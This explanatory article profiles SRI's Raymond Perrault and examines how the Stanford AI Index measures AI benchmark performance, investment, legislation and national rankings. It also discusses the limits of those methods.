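# Raymond Perrault and how the Stanford AI Index measures AI progress

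## Who Raymond Perrault is and what the AI Index sets out to do

C. Raymond Perrault is a computer scientist at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California. For several years he helped lead the AI Index, a yearly report of data on artificial intelligence published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its ninth edition came out in April 2026 and covers what AI systems can do, how much money goes into them, how widely people use them and what governments do about them.

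### Perrault's career

Perrault recalled in an interview for SRI's *The Future of AI* that he enrolled in McGill University's first programming class in the late 1960s. He earned a degree in mathematics there and a doctorate at the University of Michigan, then taught computer science at the University of Toronto until he joined SRI in 1983. According to his SRI staff biography, *C. Raymond Perrault*, he and his Toronto students were the first to apply planning and speech act theory to conversation between people and computers.

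Speech act theory treats an utterance as something a speaker does for a purpose. Suppose a traveler asks a station clerk, "Do you know when the Montreal train leaves?" A clerk who answers only "yes" has understood the words but missed the request. To give a helpful answer, a computer program has to infer the plan behind the question, which is to find out the departure time and catch the train. It can then give the time, and perhaps the platform. In this kind of work, researchers write the goals, the plans and the rules for inferring them into the program.

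Today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle the traveler's question differently. They run on large language models, which are AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. These models learn the pattern of requests from the text, without anyone writing a theory of requests into them. Much of what the AI Index now reports about the abilities of AI concerns systems of this type.

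Perrault directed SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center from 1988 to 2017. From 2002 to 2009 he was also co-principal investigator of CALO, a project across many institutions to build an office assistant that would learn from its user. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for it. Stanford HAI's *Ray Perrault*, another short biography, lists Siri, the voice assistant later put on Apple's phones, among the technologies that came out of CALO. Perrault also served as president of the Association for Computational Linguistics and of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, and he co-edited the journal *Artificial Intelligence* from 2001 to 2010.

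### How the Index began and grew

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford project that started in December 2014. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research designed AI100 and, with Mary Horvitz, endowed it. The plan was for a panel of experts to assess the state of AI and its effects on people about every five years, for at least a century. Barbara Grosz chaired AI100's standing committee, and Peter Stone chaired its first panel. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) recall that the organizers had expected to have several years to shape the first study, but realized within months that AI was entering daily life too quickly to allow it. The panel's report, published in September 2016, offered expert judgment on what AI might mean for life in North American cities by 2030. The next such report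 was still years away.

*Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (Stanford News, 2017) announced the AI Index on 30 November 2017. It quoted Russ Altman, the faculty director of AI100, who said that AI100 also needed "a more continuous set of collected metrics". Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, had conceived the Index and assembled a steering committee that included Perrault, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. In *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) argued that AI researchers had a duty to explain their field clearly to outsiders, and that the public debate needed a basis in fact because so much about AI's effects was uncertain.

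From the start, the Index was a collection of at least 18 separate measures, including published papers, course enrollments, startups, job openings and media mentions. The announcement's comparison of the new Index with gross domestic product and the S&P 500 is therefore a little misleading, since each of those is a single number. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) sorts the main measures into "how much" and "how good". The "how much" measures count activity, such as conference attendance or venture capital for startups, while the "how good" measures track how well computers do tasks such as recognizing images or proving theorems. The committee also tried one combined figure, an exploratory "AI Vibrancy Index", whose name survives in the Index's current tool for ranking countries.

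Measures of how good AI systems are depend mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, is a long multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. A system's score is the share of questions it answers correctly, so scores are comparable when systems take the test under the same conditions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* says that Google's Gemini Ultra was the first large language model to reach the human level on MMLU.

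The report has grown since its first edition, though not steadily. Perrault remembers the 2017 edition as having "60-some pages". NISO's *AI Index Report 2024 Reveals Accelerating Activity* (2024), a notice from a US standards organization, lists the 2024 edition at 502 pages, and SRI (2026) gives 423 for the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) has nine chapters: research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, economy, science, medicine, education, policy and governance, and public opinion. Science and medicine shared one chapter the year before. The 2024 edition had a chapter on diversity, but the next two did not. There was no 2020 edition, so the 2026 report is the ninth. Because the contents change, a reader following one measure across the years may find that the editors stopped publishing it.

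### Its mission and its readers

In 2018 the committee described its mission as "to ground the conversation about AI in data". The current mission, as stated in Stanford HAI's *AI Index* (2026), is to provide data that are "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced". HAI intends the data for the general public as well as for people in government, research, business and the press. The addition of "globally sourced" addresses a weakness that Shoham admitted at the launch, when he called the first report still very US-centric.

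HAI says that policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have cited the Index, as have newspapers such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* and hundreds of academic papers. Companies also use it, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) mentions briefings for Accenture, IBM, Wells Fargo and Fidelity. An executive may want to know whether competitors have adopted AI, while a legislator may want to know whether a system is fair, secure and careful with private data. Perrault told SRI in 2024 that measuring fairness, security and privacy is essential for policymakers deciding how to regulate AI.

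### Who leads it and who does the work

Perrault has belonged to the AI Index steering committee since 2017 and most likely became co-chair in 2019. SRI writes that he has co-chaired it since 2017, but Shoham led the committee at the launch, and *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) still listed Shoham as the only chair and Perrault as a member in December 2018. The evidence for 2019 is Jack Clark's term as co-chair, which is listed as 2019 to 2024 on the committee's own page, Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index*. Clark and Perrault signed the 2024 edition together as co-directors.

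Clark then stepped down from the post. The 2025 edition lists Perrault as chair and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California as chair-elect, and the two signed the 2026 edition as co-chairs. Perrault is no longer on the committee's list. By late November 2026, Stanford HAI listed Gil and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce Research, as co-chairs, and Savarese also as chair-elect. Gil had also been chair-elect before she became co-chair, so this looks like a planned succession.

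The committee guides the report, and a much smaller group puts it together. Sha Sajadieh led the 2026 edition as editor-in-chief, and Loredana Fattorini managed the research. Three affiliated researchers and two students worked with them. Nestor Maslej was editor-in-chief of the previous two editions. The staff write the text and use ChatGPT and Claude to help copy-edit it, and committee members contribute to particular chapters. Stanford HAI credits Perrault in the introduction and all nine chapters of the 2026 edition, but the credits group "data, analysis, advice, and expert commentary" together, so it is unclear from them what he did in each.

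Most of the raw figures come from neither group. The 2026 edition credits seven organizations for data: Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models; the software platform GitHub; the professional network LinkedIn; the consulting firm McKinsey; and the data companies Lightcast, Quid and Zeki. The Index's staff also make some estimates of their own, such as the 2024 edition's figure of $78 million for the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4. But much of their work is selecting, checking and charting data that others have gathered.

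The 2026 edition reports that 88% of organizations use AI. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* (2026), a set of notes on the report, points out that the Index's adoption figures typically come from McKinsey's survey, not one that Stanford runs. If McKinsey changed its question or the mix of companies it asks, the percentage could change even if companies' behavior did not. So although it is natural to write "Stanford found that 88% of organizations use AI", it is a poor way to cite the number.

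### Independence and money

Companies that build AI also produce much of the evidence about it. A company that releases a new model usually publishes benchmark scores with it, but it chooses which scores to publish, and good scores attract customers and investors. Gil and Perrault wrote in their 2026 message that the leading laboratories are disclosing less and that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. Simply copying the companies' numbers would mean publishing their advertising under a university's name. The editors argue that the field needs neutral measurement because so much of its data comes from organizations with a stake in the technology's success.

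The Index itself has ties to those organizations. Four of the 18 committee members for the 2026 edition listed affiliations with companies that develop AI models: Clark at Anthropic, which he co-founded, James Manyika at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce and Shoham at AI21 Labs. Clark has since become an emeritus member, so Anthropic no longer has anyone on the sitting committee. Manyika remains, and Savarese, a Salesforce executive, is now co-chair.

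AI companies have helped to pay for the report from the beginning. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao funded the first edition together with AI100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Quid as supporting partners. Quid also supplies the Index with data. Business Data Solutions lists the same five partners for 2026 and adds the technology company Infosys, but that list is second-hand. None of these lists gives amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much funding the Index would lose if one of the companies withdrew.

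Committee members who build AI systems know which tests are no longer informative and which claims to doubt, so a purely academic committee might miss a good deal. The published findings also do not consistently favor the members' employers. In 2024, when Clark was co-director and Stanford HAI credited him on the chapters about technical performance and responsible AI, the report criticized Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for testing their models on different responsible-AI benchmarks, which makes the models' risks hard to compare. The 2026 edition has a figure more flattering to Anthropic, whose best model led its nearest Chinese rival by 2.7%, but Clark is not credited on any chapter that year. These two cases cannot rule out influence, which would be more likely to show in the choice of topics and benchmarks than in a falsified score.

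HAI responds to this worry with openness. It calls the Index an independent initiative, names the committee members and their employers, credits the contributors to each chapter, and puts the raw data and charts online for anyone to download. A skeptical reader can redo the arithmetic behind a chart, or trace an adoption figure to McKinsey and look up the question McKinsey asked. But when a supplier collects data privately, the reader can check only what the Index did with the numbers it received, and has to trust the supplier for the numbers themselves.

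## Measuring what AI systems can do

The AI Index tracks capability mainly by comparing the best AI score on a benchmark with the human score on the same test. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of that year's Index, makes this comparison for eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. The tasks range from labeling photographs to repairing software.

### How a test score becomes a point on the chart

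The editors first choose the benchmarks. For each one, they record the best score any AI system reached each year, using leaderboards, research papers, company blog posts and product announcements. They divide that score by the human baseline, the score a particular group of people reached on the same test, and plot the result by year. Eventually the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them or shows progress. Researchers call this saturation, and it is the usual reason for introducing a harder test.

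The calculation is a single division:

Share of the human baseline = best AI score ÷ human baseline × 100%

If a model answers 72% of the questions correctly where people answer 90%, it stands at 72 ÷ 90 = 80% of the baseline. A result above 100% means that the model did better than people. The highest possible result depends on the baseline, because no model can answer more than 100% of the questions correctly. The maximum is about 111% where people score 90%, and 200% where they score 50%. A higher line therefore does not necessarily mean a more impressive ability.

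The choice of comparison group matters just as much. The same 72% would be 120% of the baseline if the group had scored 60%, but 75% if a group of specialists had scored 96%. The scores below come from the 2026 chapter, and the last column divides each AI score by the human baseline.

| Benchmark | Best AI score | Human baseline | Comparison group | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 93.0% | 81.2% | Expert validators | 115% |
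| LongBench v2 (very long documents) | 57.7% | 53.7% | Experts with a 15-minute limit | 107% |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | 88.2% | 88.6% | The best human expert | Just under 100% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 66.3% | 72.4% | Computer science students | 92% |

"Human level" means something different in each row. The experts on LongBench v2 had 15 minutes, and they might well have beaten the model with much more time. The MMMU baseline is the best expert's score, and using an average expert's score instead would have put AI above 100%.

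### The main results of the 2026 edition

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. In each of its 500 tasks, the model receives the code of a Python project and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix, which automated tests then check. Stanford HAI calculates that the best AI score rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,700 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects, with answers that a program can grade. The best score reported in the AI Index rose from 8.8% in the 2025 edition to 38.3% in the 2026 edition. The editors show no human baseline for this test, so readers can't tell from the scores how much closer AI systems have come to human performance.

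OSWorld tests AI agents, models that can take actions as well as answer, with 369 tasks on a working computer, such as managing files or moving information between programs. The best success rate rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, though the editors point out that agents still fail about one attempt in three. For comparison, the students who set the baseline failed more than one in four.

The fourth result is that AI systems' abilities are uneven. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems in 2025 and earned a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had won silver, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the computation took days. Yet on ClockBench, a test of reading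 the time on 180 different analog clocks, the best model was right only 50.1% of the time (50.6% in the body of the chapter), while people were right 90.1% of the time. When models got the time wrong, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

AI does some very hard tasks well and fails at others that people find easy, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. The headline comparison is slightly unfair because the clock score belongs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the medal to a Google system, but single models are uneven too. Claude Opus 4.6 was the top model on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, yet it read 8.9% of the clocks correctly. Even if a model has won a gold medal in mathematics, employers should test it on their own tasks, including the ones that look trivial.

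### Why SWE-bench appears to have two scores for 2024

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that AI systems solved 71.7% of SWE-bench problems in 2024, but the 2026 edition uses a starting figure of about 60% for the same year.

The figures differ partly because they use different units. The 71.7% is a share of problems solved, while the 60% is a share of the human baseline. The 2026 team must also have started from a lower score for 2024, because a score of 71.7% would equal 60% of the human baseline only if people had solved 119.5% of the problems, which is impossible.

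The second reason is probably that the editors changed which results they count. A model attempts these tasks through a surrounding program that lets it open files, run commands and try again, and a better program raises the score. OpenAI announced the 71.7% figure for its o3 model in December 2024. For the 2026 chapter's chart of raw SWE-bench Verified scores, the editors accepted only results from one common program, so that differences would reflect the models. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study of how SWE-bench grades answers, lists o3 at 58.4% with a common program of this kind.

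The arithmetic is still uncertain because Stanford HAI doesn't state a human baseline for SWE-bench. The highest score in its chart of raw results is 76.8%. If that is nearly 100% of the baseline, the baseline is about 77%, and the 2024 starting point was about 46% of problems solved. o3 scored higher than that on either set-up, so the editors may have left it out of the 2024 results. OpenAI did not release o3 to the public until April 2025.

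The 71.7% and 60% figures do not belong on the same trend line. "Nearly 100%" is a percentage of the human baseline, not the share of problems that AI solved. The figure is easy to misread because the chapter leaves out the words "of the human baseline" in the sentence that gives it.

### What Perrault and his colleagues warned about in 2020

Perrault knew about such weaknesses long before the 2026 edition. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarizes a workshop that the AI Index held at Stanford on 30 October 2019, with over 150 experts and more than 40 talks. The paper lists six problems raised there: how to define AI, measure technical progress, use publication data, measure AI's effects on the economy, measure its effects on society, and assess the risks of systems already in use.

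Their discussion of technical progress contains two warnings about benchmarks, one of which is about overfitting. Researchers compare their methods on the same public dataset and keep whatever raises the score. Some of those changes make the system better at the task in general, but others only exploit peculiarities of that dataset, such as the kinds of problem it contains, so the score overstates progress.

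*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a collection of newer problems of the same type as those in SWE-bench. The same methods scored much lower on the new collection under identical settings. Within it, the success rate was 23.0% on problems from software projects that SWE-bench had used and 18.9% on problems from other projects. This four-point gap is consistent with overfitting, but it is small compared with scores of over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, so the newer problems may also be harder.

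A benchmark can also accept wrong answers. *SWE-ABS* kept the SWE-bench Verified problems and made the automated tests stricter. Claude 4.5 Opus's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, and the other four leading entries lost between 15 and 17.4 points. Claude stayed first and the order hardly changed, though second and third place swapped. The original benchmark is therefore fairly reliable for choosing between models, but much less reliable for judging how close any of them is to doing the job.

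The other warning is that researchers abandon easy datasets for harder ones, which makes progress difficult to track over time. Suppose the best model scores 95% on an old test and 40% on its replacement. The 55-point drop comes from the change of test. Unless someone runs the same models on both tests, nobody can combine the scores into a single trend.

This has happened repeatedly in coding. The 2025 technical chapter had sections on HumanEval, which tests models on writing short programs, and BigCodeBench, which tests them on writing programs that draw on many software libraries. The 2026 chapter has neither section, although only HumanEval was saturated. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, puts the best BigCodeBench scores at around 60%, far below the human baseline of 97%, so readers lost that series while it was still informative.

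SWE-bench Verified is now also falling out of use. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 of its 500 problems. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has switched its public dashboard to a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In this case, scores for the same model link the old and new series. According to *Vibe Coding*, Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The review treats the gap as a measure of how inflated the old scores were, but SWE-bench Pro is also harder by design, and the two causes are difficult to separate.

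Mishra and colleagues also reported a warning from Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, who told the workshop that comparisons with humans often underestimate human performance. He added that systems with high scores on narrow tasks often fail when someone alters the examples slightly. Dividing scores by the human baseline puts old and new tests on one scale, which partly makes up for breaks in the series. But if the baseline is too low, this method makes AI look better than it is.

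### What the 2026 edition confirms

The 2026 editors devote three pages to the limits of benchmarks, and many of their findings match those of the 2020 paper. Audits of widely used tests found poor documentation, no reporting of statistical significance and no scripts for repeating the results. Critics accused Meta of using specially tuned variants of its Llama 4 model to rank higher on a leaderboard, and of possibly training on test questions, which Meta disputed. Training on the questions, which researchers call contamination, is worse than ordinary overfitting because the model may remember the answers.

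Stanford HAI reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The numbers come from Truong and colleagues (2025), who used patterns in models' answers to find suspicious questions for experts to review. But the editors label the axis of their chart "Precision@50", which normally means the share of a method's 50 most suspicious items that prove to be faulty, not the error rate for the whole test. It is worth checking the original study before quoting the 42%.

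The decline in disclosure that Gil and Perrault noted in their message covers training code, dataset sizes and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Stanford HAI finds that the most capable systems are among the least transparent. Overfitting and contamination are harder to detect because outsiders cannot search the training data. Non-standard prompting makes comparisons between models even less reliable.

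The chapter links to an example from April 2025, when o3 scored lower in an outside benchmark test than OpenAI had first implied. The editors still state that they assume company-reported scores are accurate. Their small staff could hardly rerun every test, and many of their figures come from independent leaderboards. But under this assumption, a company's mistake or flattering test set-up can enter the Index uncorrected, so readers have reason to check the source note under each chart.

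### Reporting on responsible AI

The Index groups fairness, privacy, security, safety and transparency under responsible AI. Progress in this area is often hard to measure because developers have not published scores. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had published for seven prominent models on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible AI benchmarks. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible responsible AI results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks.

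A company with an empty entry may still have done the testing. Developers run internal safety tests and pay people to attack their models in search of weaknesses, but they rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Some qualities are also hard to score universally. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool, for example, may be useless in a clinic. That excuse is weaker for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because they apply to nearly every chatbot.

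A reported score in the responsible AI table is not always reassuring. The table lists Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests, as a security benchmark. The technical chapter uses the same test to measure what agents can do, and there the best success rate rises from 15% in 2024 to 93%. A high score means that a model is good at breaking into systems. Regulators can learn about a danger from the score, but not whether the developer has controlled it.

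The Index also reports incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its human editors review each case, and they see more of what English-language media cover. The OECD's automated monitor, which searches news in many languages, found 435 in January 2026 alone. Both counts are rising steeply, but the difference between them shows how much the total depends on how incidents are collected. Wider use of AI or closer press attention could also explain part of the rise.

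### How quickly a yearly figure goes out of date

The scores in the 2026 edition date from early that year, and the editors warn that newer models may have passed them. On some tests, newer models did so within months. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

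Between two editions of the Index, AI systems went from solving almost none of the benchmark to solving nearly all of it. Astra's two scores differ by 30 points, which shows why a score is incomplete without a description of how the test was run. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version, so whether it beat Astra depends on which of Astra's scores is used.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, which isn't capped at 100% as a test score is. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing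 roughly tenfold a year. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

A time horizon is easier to relate to work than a percentage on an exam, and it can keep rising after scores on a test like SWE-bench Verified have neared the maximum. But the tasks are mostly software tasks, so the figure does not apply to nursing or law. A model with a 27-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks of that length, which would be unacceptable in many jobs. METR obtained the 27-hour figure on new, harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. The long series therefore has a break similar to the one Perrault and his co-authors described in 2020.

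Replacing tests still works when the new material is hard and unfamiliar enough. Epoch AI, a research group that supplies some of the Index's data, built FrontierMath from original mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. In the Index's 2025 edition, the best systems solved 2% of them. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, as Benjamin Todd noted in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Epoch then set a more open-ended task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a method for training AI that was as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

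These low scores are the best evidence that evaluators can still build tests with room for progress. Such tests are expensive. Epoch spent thousands of dollars on experiments for a single task. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether they could have invented it.

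## Counting investment and policy, and ranking countries

It is difficult to decide which dollars and which laws have to do with AI, and the 2020 workshop paper listed the definition of AI first among its problems. Money and laws may still look easier to measure than ability, because a benchmark has to be replaced when it becomes too easy and a dollar doesn't.

### How the Index counts investment

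The AI Index takes its investment figures from Quid's database of deals. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* defines corporate investment as the sum of mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, public offerings of shares, and private investment. Private investment means private financing, such as venture capital, and the figure covers only AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013.

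In 2025 corporate investment in AI came to $581.7 billion worldwide, 69% more than the $344.7 billion of private investment. Mergers and acquisitions made up most of the difference, at $214.4 billion. An acquisition mainly pays a company's previous owners, so the private figure is the better guide to how much new money AI startups have to spend.

The United States received $285.9 billion of the private investment, or 83%. China came second with $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom third with $5.9 billion. A few very large deals strongly affect these totals. Only 28 of the year's 5,505 private deals exceeded $1 billion, but OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than three times China's total. Another 324 of the 5,505 deals had undisclosed amounts. The editors' average of $66.5 million per deal matches their total only if those 324 are left out of the count, so the total seems to include no money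 from them.

Private investment also excludes what established companies spend from their own revenue. Google reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025, which the Index tracks separately. A listed company such as China's Baidu can train a large model without adding to its country's private investment total.

The editors also warn that private investment figures probably understate how much capital China directs toward AI. China's government sets up investment funds, called government guidance funds, that seek financial returns while serving its priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

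The omission is large. From 2013 to 2025 the United States attracted $757.3 billion in private AI investment and China $131.8 billion, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. Adding the $184 billion to China's total lowers the ratio to 2.4 to 1. This is only a rough check, because the periods differ, some deals may appear in both figures, and the US total still leaves out government money. But it shows that the 23 to 1 ratio for private investment in 2025 is a poor estimate of the difference in total spending.

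### How the Index counts policy

The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts the AI-related bills that G20 countries have passed, using Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. These countries passed none in 2016 and 11 in 2025. Over the whole period, the United States passed 25, South Korea 17, and France and Japan 10 each.

China passed one AI bill. The count excludes a rule Chinese regulators finalized in March 2025 because it is not a bill, though it requires labels on AI-generated content and affects every company offering such content there. The chart also omits the European Union, whose AI Act is among the most far-reaching AI laws. The editors add that a large bill with several AI provisions counts once, and that "volume is also not a measure of significance".

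The count of AI-related state laws in the US rose from fewer than 10 in 2020 to 150 in 2025, including 20 from California. The editors include a law if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". This search could miss a law on "automated decision systems" but would include a budget bill that mentions "artificial intelligence" once.

Laws with opposing aims also count the same. Colorado's 2024 act targets discrimination by algorithms in hiring, housing and medical care. Montana's 2025 act protects a "right to compute" and limits what the government may restrict. Each adds one to the total. A Texas act also adds one, although legislators removed most of its duties on private companies before passing it.

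The count of federal regulations has the same problem. The number rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025, and the Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58. The 2025 regulations include an order that replaced President Biden's 2023 framework for safe AI and another that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. They also include an export-control rule from January 2025 that the Trump administration rescinded in May. A reader who saw only the count might conclude that federal control of AI tightened in 2025, when it mostly loosened.

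The Index has also counted how often legislators mention AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to compare countries, and by its count the UK's parliament mentioned AI most often in 2023. The 2026 policy chapter instead counts witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress, who numbered 5 in 2017, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share grew from 13% to 37%, while academia's fell from 26% to 15%. These figures show that legislators are paying attention to AI and whom they are hearing from, but not what the witnesses asked for, which could be a subsidy or a ban.

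Public spending comes closer to measuring commitment, but it is hard to compare across borders. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI from 2013 to 2024, and European countries, including the UK, committed about $3.7 billion. But $15.9 billion of the US total was grants, which the European figure leaves out for lack of data. US contracts came to $3.9 billion, almost the same as Europe's. Even this comparison is rough, because European records often give a contract's maximum value instead of the amount spent. The editors present the two regions separately for these reasons.

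### How the Vibrancy Tool combines the counts

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a composite index that rescales, weights and averages many of these measures to give each country a single score. Perrault is one of its seven authors. The version released in November 2024 covers 36 countries and has 42 indicators, such as patents granted and private investment. The indicators are grouped into eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure.

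The indicators come in different units, so the tool first puts each on a scale from 0 to 100. The lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

Rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

It then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars:

Pillar score = sum of (indicator weight × rescaled value) ÷ sum of indicator weights

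Country score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) ÷ sum of pillar weights

Four senior members of the AI Index team each chose weights between 0 and 10, and the tool uses the medians. Research and development has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion have 2 each, and diversity has 1. The weights reflect data quality as well as importance. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others.

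The most an indicator can add to a country's score is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. The table lists this maximum for a few indicators, using the default weights.

| Indicator | Pillar | Most it can add to the score |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws passed | Policy and governance | 4.4 points |
| Having a national AI strategy | Policy and governance | 4.4 points |
| Internet speed | Infrastructure | 3.7 points |
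| Notable AI models produced | Research and development | 3.7 points |
| Private investment in AI | Economy | 3.6 points |

The number of laws passed, despite the weaknesses described above, can therefore change a country's score more than private investment or the number of important models it produces. Investment as a whole counts for about 12 points, more than the table shows, because three other indicators cover the remaining kinds of deal. Still, a government can gain as many points by publishing a strategy document as by passing more AI laws than any other country.

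### What rescaling does to investment

When one country is far ahead in private investment, the first formula gives the others low values. In 2023 the United States received $67.22 billion and China $7.76 billion. If the lowest country received roughly nothing, China's rescaled value would be 7.76 ÷ 67.22 × 100 = 11.5. With the 2025 figures, it would be 12.41 ÷ 285.88 × 100 = 4.3. These are illustrations, not published scores, but the pattern would hold for any low minimum.

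China's investment rose by 60% between those years, but its score on this indicator fell by more than half because American investment more than quadrupled. In the 2025 figures, every country except the United States scores between 0 and 4.3. At the default weight, the indicator would add 3.6 points to the American overall score and less than 0.2 to any other country's, so it would barely separate the other 35 countries.

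### How the tool fills gaps

Where a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool uses the median of the countries that do. Fattorini and colleagues chose this method partly to avoid the biases of more complicated ones. It is reasonable for an occasional gap, but 45% of Russia's indicators and 43% of Saudi Arabia's had no data for 2023. The team included both countries for their strategic importance, although neither met the usual threshold for data coverage, and it advises caution with the results for both.

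Only about 15 of the 36 countries had data on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The rest were assigned the median of those countries' values. If some of them had produced no foundation models, they still got credit for them.

When an indicator has no data for any country in a given year, the tool drops it and spreads its weight over the others. It dropped semiconductor exports for 2023, and three more indicators had a weight of zero because so few countries reported them. The 2023 ranking therefore uses 38 of the 42 indicators. The rankings for 2017 to 2019 use even fewer because there was no responsible AI data before 2019 and no public opinion data before 2020. Part of any long-term trend in the scores may come from adding these data.

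### How stable the ranking is

The 2024 release ranked the United States first for 2023, with 70.06 points, and China second, with 40.17. The UK followed with 27.21 and India with 25.54. Only about nine points separated the UK from Singapore in tenth place, and the release warned that small changes in the weights can reorder countries so close together. Dividing the measures by population put Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third.

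HAI updated the tool in November 2025 and extended it to 2024. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* reports that India rose from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, and the UK from sixth to fifth. But the earlier release had placed India fourth and the UK third for 2023. The update therefore lowered both countries' 2023 rankings by three places, which must be due to a change in the method or the data.

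*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes the update as refining the coverage of indicators and streamlining the set. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the team cut the indicators used for scoring from 42 to 23 and the pillars from eight to seven. AffairsCloud's *Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, an exam-preparation page, gives the same numbers and adds that a new talent pillar replaced education and diversity. Outlook Business still reports 42 indicators in eight areas, probably from the previous release.

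The loss of the education pillar may explain some of the UK's fall. The UK had the most English-language AI study programs, and education could add up to 5.7 points to a country's score. In the 2024 release, the UK led sixth-place France by only 4.7 points. India's drop has no such obvious explanation. Revised data may have contributed to both declines.

India's rise from seventh to third is more credible than a change measured from its fourth place in the older release, because both positions come from the newer release. A government that compared the two releases would see India gain one place, while one that used only the newer release would see it gain four. The top of the table is steadier, with the United States first and China second by wide margins in both releases. Lower down, the new scores are even closer together. South Korea is fourth with 17.24 points and Canada tenth with 15.56,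 so it would be sensible to treat the seven countries from fourth to tenth as roughly level.

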